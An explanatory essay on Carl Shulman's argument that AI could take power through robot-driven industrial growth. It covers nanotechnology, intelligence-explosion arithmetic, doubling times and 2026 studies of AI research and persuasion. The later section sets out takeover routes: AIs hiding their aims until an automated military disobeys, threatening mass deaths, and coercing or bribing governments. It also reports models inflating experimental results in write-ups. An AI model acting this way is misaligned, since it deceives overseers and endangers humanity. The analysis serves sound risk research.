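# Carl Shulman's argument that AI could gain decisive power through robots and industry

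## Before 2023: the nanotechnology scenario and Shulman's starting premise

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of civilisation against the wishes of humans. Anyone who argues that this could happen has to explain how software on servers could come to control the physical world, and whether it would first need years of experiments. In two long interviews in 2023 and 2024, the researcher Carl Shulman gave an answer that uses only familiar kinds of machinery. AI would direct human workers, convert existing factories to make robots, and then have the robots and factories build more of themselves at a rising rate. The older answer was nanotechnology, which here means molecule-sized machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves.

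### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. A clearer statement appears in a magazine feature by Rudy Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, which consists mostly of letters between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate. Drexler proposed to steer chemical reactions by mechanically holding reactive molecules in the right position. Machines inside desktop-sized "nanofactories" would do this, with computers for control and conveyors for transport. Small devices would join molecules into parts, and larger devices would join the parts into products big enough to see, which could include more nanofactories.

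Drexler expected enormous output from such a system, because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often. The inputs would also be cheap. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. A machine like that which could copy itself would soon no longer depend on anyone else's factories, which is why the idea appealed to people thinking about AI takeover.

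Smalley thought the chemistry would not work. In a 2001 article he had argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control each atom, and that these would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler answered that his designs had no fingers, since atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours and need nothing else to hold them. That reply seems to answer the objection about fingers, but Smalley then raised a harder one. Enzymes do precise chemistry, but they work in water, and water-based chemistry cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Without water, he argued, pushing two molecules together would mostly produce the wrong reaction. He suspected that the reactions a mechanical arm could reliably perform made up "a very, very short list".

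Drexler answered that a designer can pick reactants and positions that avoid most side reactions, and he cited the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. But he had no working device to show, and the two men disagreed more at the end than at the start. Drexler also conceded that nanofactories would take a coordinated engineering effort in several stages, which matters for the timing question. Each generation of crude molecular machines would help build a better one.

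### Nanotechnology as a route to takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the idea its best-known use in AI safety in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). In Yudkowsky's scenario, a superintelligent AI gets people to make a first generation of molecular machinery without knowing its purpose. That machinery builds better machinery, which copies itself, spreads around the world and kills everyone at about the same moment. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might find something better.

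Yudkowsky thinks a mind much smarter than a human could avoid years of experiments by learning from much less evidence than humans need. He adds that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be impractical, so an AI that succeeds must apply what it learned elsewhere. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* disputes this last step, arguing that most of what the AI would have to learn is specific to nanomachines and that experiments on other things do not supply that data. The essay accepts that an AI might eventually succeed, and argues only that humans could probably delay it.

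These two positions partly address different questions. Yudkowsky is concerned with how much a mind can learn from an observation, while the reply is about whether the observation exists yet. Neither includes an estimate in months, and such estimates are rare. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* could name only one public attempt to estimate how much sooner a large AI workforce would deliver a particular technology, and that one was about solar power.

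In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Spectator, they write that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first, and might have to manipulate them. They clearly expect readers to doubt the technology. Their online *Resources for Chapter 6* lists questions the book addresses, including whether they are imagining "impossible sci-fi technology" and whether a decisive technological advantage would take a long time to develop. A Lawfare reviewer counted "would misaligned AI actually succeed?" among three questions the book leaves open.

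### Why Shulman set nanotechnology aside

In 2023 Carl Shulman was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He had been writing about fast AI progress for years, including a guest post in the blog debate between Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky on the subject.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised Drexler's ideas in the June 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Shulman replied that fast self-copying is certainly possible, because living things do it. Some bacteria divide every 20 to 60 minutes if they have plenty of food, and the fastest cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in a day under ideal conditions. He treated it as a separate question whether artificial chemistry could match this in a form that connects to computers. He noted the controversy over whether Drexler's version would work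 and how effective it would be. He bet that technology would surpass biology "in some important ways", but added, "I think it's better not to lean on that". He thought many of the same conclusions follow from premises that more people accept.

Smalley could be right about every reaction on the list and Shulman's argument would not be affected, because it relies on robots, car plants and chip factories. Growth would be slower, since Shulman's robots and factories take months to double, while bacteria take minutes or hours. The argument still needs a very capable AI to start the process, and it depends mostly on that premise.

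### The intelligence explosion as a calculation

The starting premise is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so progress speeds itself up. People have described this in words since the 1960s. Shulman prefers to ask how much harder research gets, a question with a numerical answer.

The best data are on computer chips. Shulman drew on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and on his own earlier analysis at MIRI. Over the period the paper covers, the computing that a dollar buys rose about a millionfold, or 20 doublings. The research workforce behind it grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of researchers went with nearly five doublings of computing per dollar. Shulman says "over four", and the annual growth rates that Patel quotes from the paper, 35% and 7%, give about 4.4.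 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* uses the same totals but reports a fivefold gain per doubling of investment, which looks like a slip because five doublings is a 32-fold gain.

By these figures, the industry needed 18 times as many people to keep up the same pace, but Shulman argues that progress would speed up once computers can do the researchers' work. At the historical ratio, each doubling of computing takes about 16% more research effort than the one before. But if chips can run AI researchers, each doubling of computing also doubles the research workforce. Twice as many workers then face a task 16% larger, so they finish it in 58% of the time. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes seven and the third four, and the infinite series adds up to less than two and a half years. No real process would complete that series,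 but the arithmetic shows why this kind of growth accelerates.

Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles output. If output less than doubles, each step takes longer than the last and progress fades. The historical figure for chips is far above that threshold, but the figure for AI software, which matters more here, is less certain. Shulman guessed that each doubling of software efficiency takes 25% to 35% more effort than the previous one, so if the first doubling took eight months, the second would take about five. 80,000 Hours thinks the empirical estimates leave a good chance that software is above the threshold, but admits that it could be below. Anson Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, are more doubtful about the whole exercise and call the data and assumptions in this debate shakier than most people realise.

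Shulman himself said the loop works only if computing can stand in for all the inputs that research needs. "If there are other inputs that you need eventually those become a bottleneck", he told Patel. Chip time for experiments is an obvious candidate, because a million AI researchers would have to share the same machines. Shulman agreed that tests on very large models would stay expensive, and expected AIs to learn what they could from small networks and problems instead.

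Patel raised another possible bottleneck. A handful of exceptional people, such as Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, might produce most of the breakthroughs, in which case an AI that helps everybody else would hardly matter. Shulman saw "a lot of truth" in the general worry about bottlenecks. But he thought an AI that did only some parts of the work in enormous quantity, such as writing billions of practice problems for other AIs, could still speed up progress a good deal. On his account, the explosion begins roughly when AI adds as much to progress as the human researchers do, well before it matches humans at everything. If bottlenecks are severe, he said, the gains will arrive late and all together, once AI can do the entire job.

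### Software first, then chips, then robots

The chip calculation leaves out the months it takes to manufacture a better chip design. The new design also doesn't improve existing chips, whereas a company can run a better algorithm on every chip it owns as soon as it installs it. Shulman therefore expects AIs to work first on software, then on new chips, and last on robots and factories, because the world has so few suitable ones to start with. In 2023 the robot industry made only hundreds of thousands of industrial machines a year.

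A middle category is equipment that software can already operate, and Shulman's example is cars. AIs would improve the driving software in simulation, then run many cars in parallel to collect any data the simulation lacked. He expected the same method to produce very good controllers for robots. This only partly answers the question about years of experiments, because physical trials still have to happen. In his account, though, simulation replaces some of them, many machines can run the rest in parallel, and the AIs designing the trials are already far better at research than the ones that began the process.

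Software gains eventually run out as algorithms approach the best that the available hardware allows. Shulman estimated that by then the computers behind a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars could run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds. These would have human abilities plus far more training, higher speed and the option of copying themselves, but he did not assume that any of them would think in ways humans cannot. He then considers what this workforce could do in the physical world.

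### AI research by AI in late 2026

In 2023 all of this was a forecast. Researchers can now test parts of it, and the results point in two directions.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, which is close to the skill that Patel thought only a few people had. Each model got eight open-ended problems in AI research and up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip per problem. The model decided what to try, and a separate coding agent did the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each problem set the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, which means it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. The uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37), and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than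 any single model's figure. Since December 2025 the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

If experiments are the scarce input, this is the skill that gets the most out of them. When Jaffe and Sherburn fed their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, its probability that gains in this skill alone could sustain a runaway rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, with good reason. If chip time is left aside, the quality of the tested models' final results shows no such acceleration and doubles only every 14.6 months. The tasks are also small and come with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of them, efficiency roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The tested models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth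 solving.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality. They found no component that was new to the literature in 540 final submissions by models, but the human experts produced none either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to invent much.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set a task that did require invention. They asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to devise a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reworking older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both also repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look stronger than they were. A human would have had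 to check everything, which reduces the labour that automation saves. This was one test against one technique, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast", but they concluded that in October 2026 AI was still far from automating AI research. Two case studies in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* support the same conclusion.

The most likely interpretation is that models are now very good at improving a metric they are given, and much weaker when they have to find the idea themselves. Shulman's threshold requires only that AI add about as much to the pace of research as people do. A laboratory might reach that point by having AI run a very large number of experiments while humans still supply the ideas. Neither study measured the pace of a whole laboratory. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty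 and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR warned in November that it is getting harder for tests to keep up with these abilities.

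## June 2023: how AI could multiply robots and factories

By this point in the interview, Shulman had described a huge workforce of AIs with almost no way to move physical objects. Better software would let them run existing machines, but Patel doubted that robots were yet dexterous enough for most physical work.

Shulman answered by going through what a human body provides. Many factory and office jobs need no body at all, he said, and wheels can often replace legs. That leaves hands as the scarcest part. Robot hands were expensive in 2023. Shulman said this was because very few were made, partly for lack of software that could use them well.

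### People as the hands

Until there are enough robots, people would do the physical work by following step-by-step instructions from AI. A worker with no training would wear a headset and carry a smartphone so the AI could see the job and talk them through it. Shulman pointed out that even in an advanced factory, people spend much of the day looking at things and deciding what to change. He guessed that hand movements make up about 10% of the work in an economy. If AI took over the rest, a rich country could do roughly ten times as much manual work.

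He also expected large gains in poorer countries. Average income worldwide was around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earned over $100,000, so he thought output per worker could rise five- or tenfold. He admitted that this ignores the time it takes to build new tools. This is a big omission, since builders in rich countries earn more partly because they have machines such as excavators. Workers who learned the same skills from an AI coach would still need those machines.

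Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tried to quantify the whole process in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They use the term "industrial explosion" for a period in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots at a rising rate. Their work is not entirely independent of Shulman's, because he had advised Davidson on an earlier model of AI-driven growth.

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed human labour to bring a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. They estimate that individual workers would become twice as productive, better management would make firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as people left desk jobs. Together these give a twelvefold increase, which they round down to ten. The threefold figure is roughly the productivity lead that top firms have over the average firm, and some of that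 lead probably comes from better equipment.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *The Industrial Explosion* doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because most of the world's workers already do manual work and many office workers might prefer unemployment to a factory job. David Manheim thought the estimated gain for individual workers could be far too low, since a few people may be many times better than average. Benjamin Todd replied that studies clearly show such extreme differences only in fairly elite knowledge work.

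A smaller gain would still be useful, because this stage only has to last until robots take over. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also thinks more people might crowd into factories during the early boom. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra suggests measuring the transition by how many people a given population of AIs depends on and how much expertise those people need. Cotra thinks AI that needs no people at all is more likely than not within ten years.

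### A billion robots a year

The better industrial robots of 2023 cost around $50,000, and the robot industry took in tens of billions of dollars a year. Carmakers built over 60 million cars a year and took in more than $2 trillion. Shulman proposed converting car plants to make robots, much as the United States converted civilian factories to military production over several years in the Second World War. He said that if the converted plants produced the same mass of machinery as before, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year.

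The masses do match. At about 1.5 tonnes each, 60 million cars weigh 90 million tonnes, as much as a billion 90 kg robots. But a car sells for about $22 per kilogram, while a 90 kg robot at $50,000 costs about $560 per kilogram. Shulman said that cars were worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots, which understates a 25-fold difference. Mass production would remove some of that difference, but a robot has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, and they take more machine time to make.

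*Once robots can do physical jobs*, a set of rough estimates whose author credits Shulman, also projects production of a billion robots a year in under five years. One reader compared this with American production of combat aircraft during the war, which by the reader's quick check rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. At that pace, production of 10,000 humanoid robots a year would grow 80- to 160-fold in five years, to about a million a year, though the reader took the comparison to support growth to a billion. The same reader guessed that superintelligent management could raise production to a billion within about a year, which has no precedent. Binder's model of the US economy gives an intermediate figure, with robot production rising from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

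Another reader's estimate that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production is probably several times too high. It implies about 2.4 kg of lithium per robot, and a battery containing that much would weigh roughly as much as the robot.

A slow start would not ruin Shulman's argument. If conversion yielded ten million robots a year instead of a billion, the robots would have to multiply a hundredfold to catch up, which takes fewer than seven doublings. He imagined the industry growing to ten times the size of today's car industry and making ten billion robots a year, by which point human manual labor would hardly matter. How soon that happens depends on the doubling time, which is the time a whole system of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment needs to produce another of the same size.

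### Why payback time is not doubling time

Shulman began with an easier quantity, payback time, which is how long a machine takes to produce value equal to its price. A chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars and does work worth $100 an hour pays for itself in a few weeks. A $50,000 robot that replaces top factory workers around the clock might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, so it would pay for itself within months. Patel pointed out that this was a financial return. Shulman agreed and said the physical return would diverge from it.

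One reason is that payback time depends on today's wages and prices. Skilled work is expensive because skilled people are scarce, and abundant AI would end that scarcity. The value of a robot's work would then fall, and so would the cost of everything other robots make. Growth depends instead on how much robot time, material and machinery it takes to build the next robot.

The other reason is amortisation, which means spreading a factory's cost over the years it is in use. If a factory lasts ten years, each year's robots have to cover only a tenth of its cost. But a system that doubles in one year needs a second factory by the end of that year, so the first year's output has to cover the whole cost. Shulman therefore multiplied the capital cost by ten.

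He then argued that savings of about the same size would cancel this out. Production on a vast scale is cheaper, AI would remove most of the wage bill, and AI engineers would improve the designs. He thought costs could fall tenfold or more, bringing the doubling time to less than a year at first and then to months.

A worked example shows how the pieces fit together. The numbers are an illustration and not Shulman's own. Suppose a robot costs P = $50,000 and produces V = $250,000 of value a year. Suppose also that 30% of its cost is plant (the factory and its equipment), which normally lasts ten years. The time T, in years, that the system needs to produce its own full cost is then

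T = (P/V) × (0.7 + 0.3 × 10/T)

The 10/T term is the amortisation penalty, which grows as T gets shorter. It raises T from 2.4 months to about ten months, with plant making up five-sixths of the total cost. If P falls tenfold, T drops to about three months.

These figures apply if the new robots sit idle until the second set is complete. If each robot starts work as soon as it is finished, growth compounds, and the doubling time is about 69% of T.

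| Change to the example | T (months) | Doubling time with continuous reinvestment (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Everything except plant becomes ten times cheaper | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| Only plant becomes ten times cheaper | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Both become ten times cheaper | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The cost of factories matters most by a wide margin. Cheap motors and sensors barely help if factories stay expensive, so a tenfold saving on robots alone would not be enough to reach Shulman's figure of a few months. Part of the saving on factories is easy to believe, since a factory that runs day and night makes more robots for the same outlay. The rest would have to come from cheaper buildings and machine tools, which is a much stronger assumption than cheaper robots.

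Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a far more detailed calculation. It uses US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could double with present-day production methods. A $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work would pay for itself in about six weeks, but the whole economy would take between nine months and 1.2 years to double, depending on how intensively it runs its equipment. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive would slow growth only moderately, because most of the capital is in other things.

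### Forethought's two estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimated the initial doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it.

They first asked how quickly factories produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. They put US manufacturing output in 2022 at $2.6 billion and the physical capital behind it at $5.4 billion. They must have meant trillions, because Binder puts all private equipment and structures in the United States at about $27 trillion. The slip doesn't affect the ratio, which gives a doubling time of about two years. They also printed the formula upside down but did the division correctly. They then reduced the doubling time to a year or less, mainly by guessing that AI could make the same equipment two to four times as productive.

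Their other method resembles the worked example above. A $100,000 humanoid robot does $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories quickly raises this to one to two years, and savings on human mental work then halve it. With their prices and the same assumed share of plant, the formula above gives about 15 months before any savings, which is within the one-to-two-year range.

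Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, somewhat longer than Shulman's figure. The main text gives the overall result as about a year, but an appendix gives it as "a few years". Real growth has been slower still. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double, although solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

The agreement between Binder and Forethought is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder was one of two people who suggested the factory method to Davidson and Hadshar, and everyone cited here assumes that AI can already do all the work. Binder's figure also assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. If it reinvested only half, output would take about 20 months to double. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows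 an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little idea of how likely it is, which seems fair.

### How short the doubling time could become

With fixed technology, robots would keep multiplying at the same rate. Davidson and Hadshar expect the rate to rise because goods usually get cheaper as producers gain experience. They estimate from data on other industries that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the robot population, and the first doubling takes a year, the population grows 512-fold in a little over five years. By then it is doubling every six or seven weeks.

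These learning curves are also relevant to Shulman's tenfold saving. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed in 2025, so making a billion would take more than 13 doublings of production. If cost halves every three doublings, the price of a robot would fall about twentyfold, and if it halves every five, about sixfold. Steel and factory buildings, which are a large part of the plant cost that dominates the calculation, have less room for such savings because the world has already made so much of both that another doubling takes enormous quantities.

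Shulman and Forethought both looked to living things to judge how fast robots and factories could ultimately multiply. The cyanobacteria that Shulman had mentioned need ideal conditions to double in a day, and the water they float in makes it hard to supply nutrients and extract a product. Fruit flies can have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks, so their numbers would double every three or four days if they all survived. Shulman noted that flies also grow brains, so biology produces computing hardware at this speed too. But a grown brain has random connections and no port for copying in a trained AI, so it would be worth less than a chip.

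Davidson and Hadshar add the example of rats, which can double in about six weeks, and take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for robots. One LessWrong reader objected that evolution never optimized for the fastest possible design, so engineers might make something that doubles faster. They might, but the examples don't show that factories can even match biological doubling times. A fruit fly hatches on food that something else has grown, whereas an industrial system has to mine its own copper and build its own power plants.

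Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed the case for weekly doublings in January 2026, on the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*. Forethought's earlier paper includes a version of the calculation, which assumes that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people had made by 2025. If learning continued until that many robots existed, the doubling time would fall to a few days on cautious assumptions and a few hours on moderate ones. On the most aggressive assumptions it would fall below a second, which suggests that the curves stop being valid well before that point. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that the calculation covers only robots, and that some other kind of equipment could get cheaper more slowly and limit overall growth.

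Other readers found Forethought too cautious, because a superintelligent AI might skip large robots and go straight to nanotechnology. Another reader noted that companies might deploy robots widely before any intelligence explosion, which would give the AIs many more machines to start with.

### Robots in 2026

By August 2026 the Chinese company Unitree was selling its child-sized G1 humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. Capable full-sized humanoids cost more. In 2025 Forethought put humanoids at $30,000 to $150,000. Binder's first estimate for 2026 was in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, eventually falling below $100,000 with mass production. So the $50,000 in the worked example is plausible for a mass-produced robot but optimistic for one made today.

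Robots have become more dexterous. Binder reports that robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, after training on recordings of people operating machines by remote control. Binder argues that hardware is no longer the obstacle, because people have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later to perform surgery. A comment on *Once robots can do physical jobs* describes a cheaper robot, which students built from about $30,000 of parts. Under a person's remote control, it made coffee, emptied a dishwasher and cooked a meal. This supports Shulman's view that better software would make existing robot hands far more useful.

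Durability is a bigger worry. Another commenter, who visits heavily automated factories in Monterrey, Mexico, described flights there full of technicians going to service the equipment. The commenter estimated that a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and wear out two engines. The author accepted that hardware costs might be twice the original estimate. In the worked example, doubling the robot's cost lengthens T from ten months to fifteen.

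Doing laundry and making coffee are also very different from machining gears or wiring a motor. If people could build a complete robot using only remotely controlled robots, that would show the hardware is ready. They could try this without waiting for better AI.

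## From factories to power: military strength, bargaining and persuasion

A billion robots would give AI power over people only if the AI could use them against human wishes. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel asked how a takeover might happen, and Shulman described two routes. In one, AIs wait while people build the robots and armies. In the other, they act before they have machines of their own, so they need leverage over people who have them. Both routes assume that human oversight of the AI has already failed.

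### The patient route

On this route, the AIs need to do little except keep quiet and do good work. Governments and companies keep building factories, chips and robots designed by AI, and all appears to go well. The takeover comes when somebody gives an order to a largely automated military and it doesn't obey. By then, humans would directly control only a small share of the weapons. A country that had never built a robot army would be in much the same position, because AI would be running its industry.

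Patel asked why anyone would agree to build a robot army. Shulman answered that the great powers distrust one another. None of them wants AI to overthrow every government, but each would fear being helpless against a rival whose industry had grown explosively. A country with a lead of a year or two could safely hold back. Once others caught up, he thought, its government might accept the risk of building a robot army because it would otherwise have to face a rival's.

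This strategy's weakness is that it is slow. Even on Forethought's accelerating schedule, a 512-fold expansion takes about five years, and the AIs would have to keep their real aims hidden throughout. Shulman thought some AIs might not wait that long, because they feared discovery or expected a later generation of AI with different aims to replace them.

### Threats and offers

An AI that moves early has plenty of intelligence but almost no equipment, so Shulman expected it to use methods that depend mainly on knowledge. If it could credibly threaten mass deaths, governments would have to deal with it much as they deal with a nuclear power. The threat might stop them from destroying its server farms, though it would not give the AI control of the world.

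Patel objected that a government should accept terrible losses rather than lose power altogether. Shulman replied that the choice would be less clear to leaders, who would be weighing certain death now against a promise of good treatment that might be true, with some hope of catching up later.

The AI could also make offers. States that lag in AI might give a great deal for the most advanced systems, and the AI would want workers, server farms and factories under its own control in exchange. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, though he could imagine the AI posing as a human group. "One might hope that", Shulman answered. He said the AI could hand over some benefits that a government could verify immediately, argue that treating humans well would take few of its resources, and warn that another country might accept if this one refused.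 It could threaten individual leaders at the same time.

Patel's objection is strong against an open bargain for a robot army, but weaker against a series of smaller deals for computing power and factories. However, the AI would also have trouble trusting a government, which could take the technology and then seize the factories.

Shulman assumed that the AI would bargain at least as well as the most effective human politicians, and probably far better. Patel gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades convincing Southern conservatives that he was their ally, took their help, and as president did the opposite of what they wanted.

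### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

Shulman drew a historical parallel with the conquistadors. He took it from Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, who had written about Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru. Small Spanish bands had better weapons and could win local battles, but alone they would have perished against much larger armies. In Mexico, groups that resented Aztec rule joined them and made up the overwhelming majority of the force that destroyed the empire. The Spanish later subjugated these allies too. Shulman concluded that human factions pursuing their own interests might carry out much of an AI takeover.

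An AI might also need fewer allies than Cortés did, because it could make its allies' weapons more accurate. Shulman said that in the invasions of Iraq, American forces inflicted about 100 casualties for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons hit their targets.

Disease complicates the parallel. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out, and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac and a large part of the population before Cortés besieged the city in 1521. In Peru an epidemic, possibly also smallpox, may have killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac and so set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Good weapons and clever alliances alone can therefore achieve less than these conquests suggest. But smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, and an AI might deliberately threaten an epidemic. Unlike the conquistadors' allies, modern governments also know that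 such alliances can end badly for the allies.

### How much persuasion adds

Patel suggested that AI propaganda could destroy a country's morale. Shulman was skeptical, saying "there's a lot of resistance to persuasion". He thought propaganda might tip the balance, but only as one tool among several.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is more sceptical still. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that people are too hard to influence, and that religious leaders, politicians and advertisers almost never change public opinion much. He accepts that a good argument from a trusted source moves people in the right direction, though often not far enough. In *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, Wiblin and Rodriguez (2025) summarise his view as being that even superhuman AI "won't be that persuasive".

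*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) has since tested how well 19 language models persuade people on 707 political issues, with a combined sample of 76,977. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Model size and tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The successful methods worked by supplying a lot of information, but they also made the models' claims less accurate. In two survey experiments with seven models, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did.

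Advertisements have small effects, so they are an easy standard to beat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They argued by text and moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

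The AI's advantage over the debaters came mostly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The advantage from speed and volume would probably shrink in negotiations with a head of state, who has advisers and can take a week to answer.

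Getting people to act is different from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,779 British adults and found that a short chat with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed. Signing a petition is also a much smaller step than, say, changing sides in a war.

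In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use by building a chatbot and giving 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the proposal had been on a ballot, those effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points.

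The stealth version had few opportunities to bring up basic income. Forty percent of its users never had a conversation that mentioned it, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage economic topics. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect among them was only about 0.06 standard deviations.

So far, Mercier looks right about mass propaganda but less right about direct conversation. Patel's propaganda chatbot would have trouble finding an audience. An AI bargaining with a government would have the government's full attention, but moving someone 13 points on a policy question is a much smaller change than persuading them to surrender.

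An AI might not need to go that far. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of an AI that shows a government official evidence that a long-time adviser is secretly disloyal. Such a false belief is only slightly crazy, but it could change who has influence in a government. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small advantage over humans in persuasion would be enough to gain power. Its author later became more doubtful that AI would soon have such an advantage, because evolution has long favored people who could persuade others. The results against champion debaters are evidence against that doubt, at least for short text chats.

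AI could also help people resist manipulation. In the second part of his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that people would need ways to test whether AI advice was honest, and that honest advice would have to gain influence faster than AI propaganda.

### Insurgents and supply chains

Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten a far richer and better-armed opponent. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars, but could not stop local violence while keeping to ethical, legal and reputational limits. An AI might ignore those limits, and it could use the cameras and microphones in billions of phones to watch everyone, which no occupying army has had the staff to do. This is a good answer for the stage when AI already controls territory and has machines to enforce its orders. Before that, it would depend on human allies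 for enforcement, and they would have their own limits and loyalties.

Shulman conceded that an AI that revealed itself early would have a relative weakness, because it would still depend on parts from around the world and on large server farms that people could find and attack. He therefore expected such an AI to stay hidden at first. If it waited patiently, this weakness would hardly matter, because the same supply chains would be building everything it needed. He thought the main protection was that a concentrated supply chain gives governments a chance to regulate before any of this starts.

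An AI's dependence on humans also affects how credible its threats are. Shulman suggested that mutual destruction might not deter an AI that cared little about losing individual copies, as long as some survived with enough equipment to rebuild industry. But he admitted that a self-sufficient industrial base would have to be very large with today's technology, and that a small one would need more advanced technology. This is a difficulty for an argument designed to avoid speculative machines. Without a self-sufficient base, an AI that carried out its threat would kill the people who supply its electricity and replace its chips, so governments would have some reason to think it was bluffing.

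### When a country has the lead

The arithmetic of growth also applies if AI is perfectly loyal to one government. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, recorded in 2024, Shulman imagined a country with a one-year lead in robotics whose industry doubled 12 times in that year. It would finish with 2¹² = 4,096 times as much as it started with. For two countries that begin level, the leader's advantage is

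R = 2^(L/T)

where L is the length of the lead and T is the doubling time.

| Doubling time (months) | Advantage from a one-year lead |
|---|---|
| 12 | 2-fold |
| 6 | 4-fold |
| 3 | 16-fold |
| 2 | 64-fold |
| 1 | 4,096-fold |

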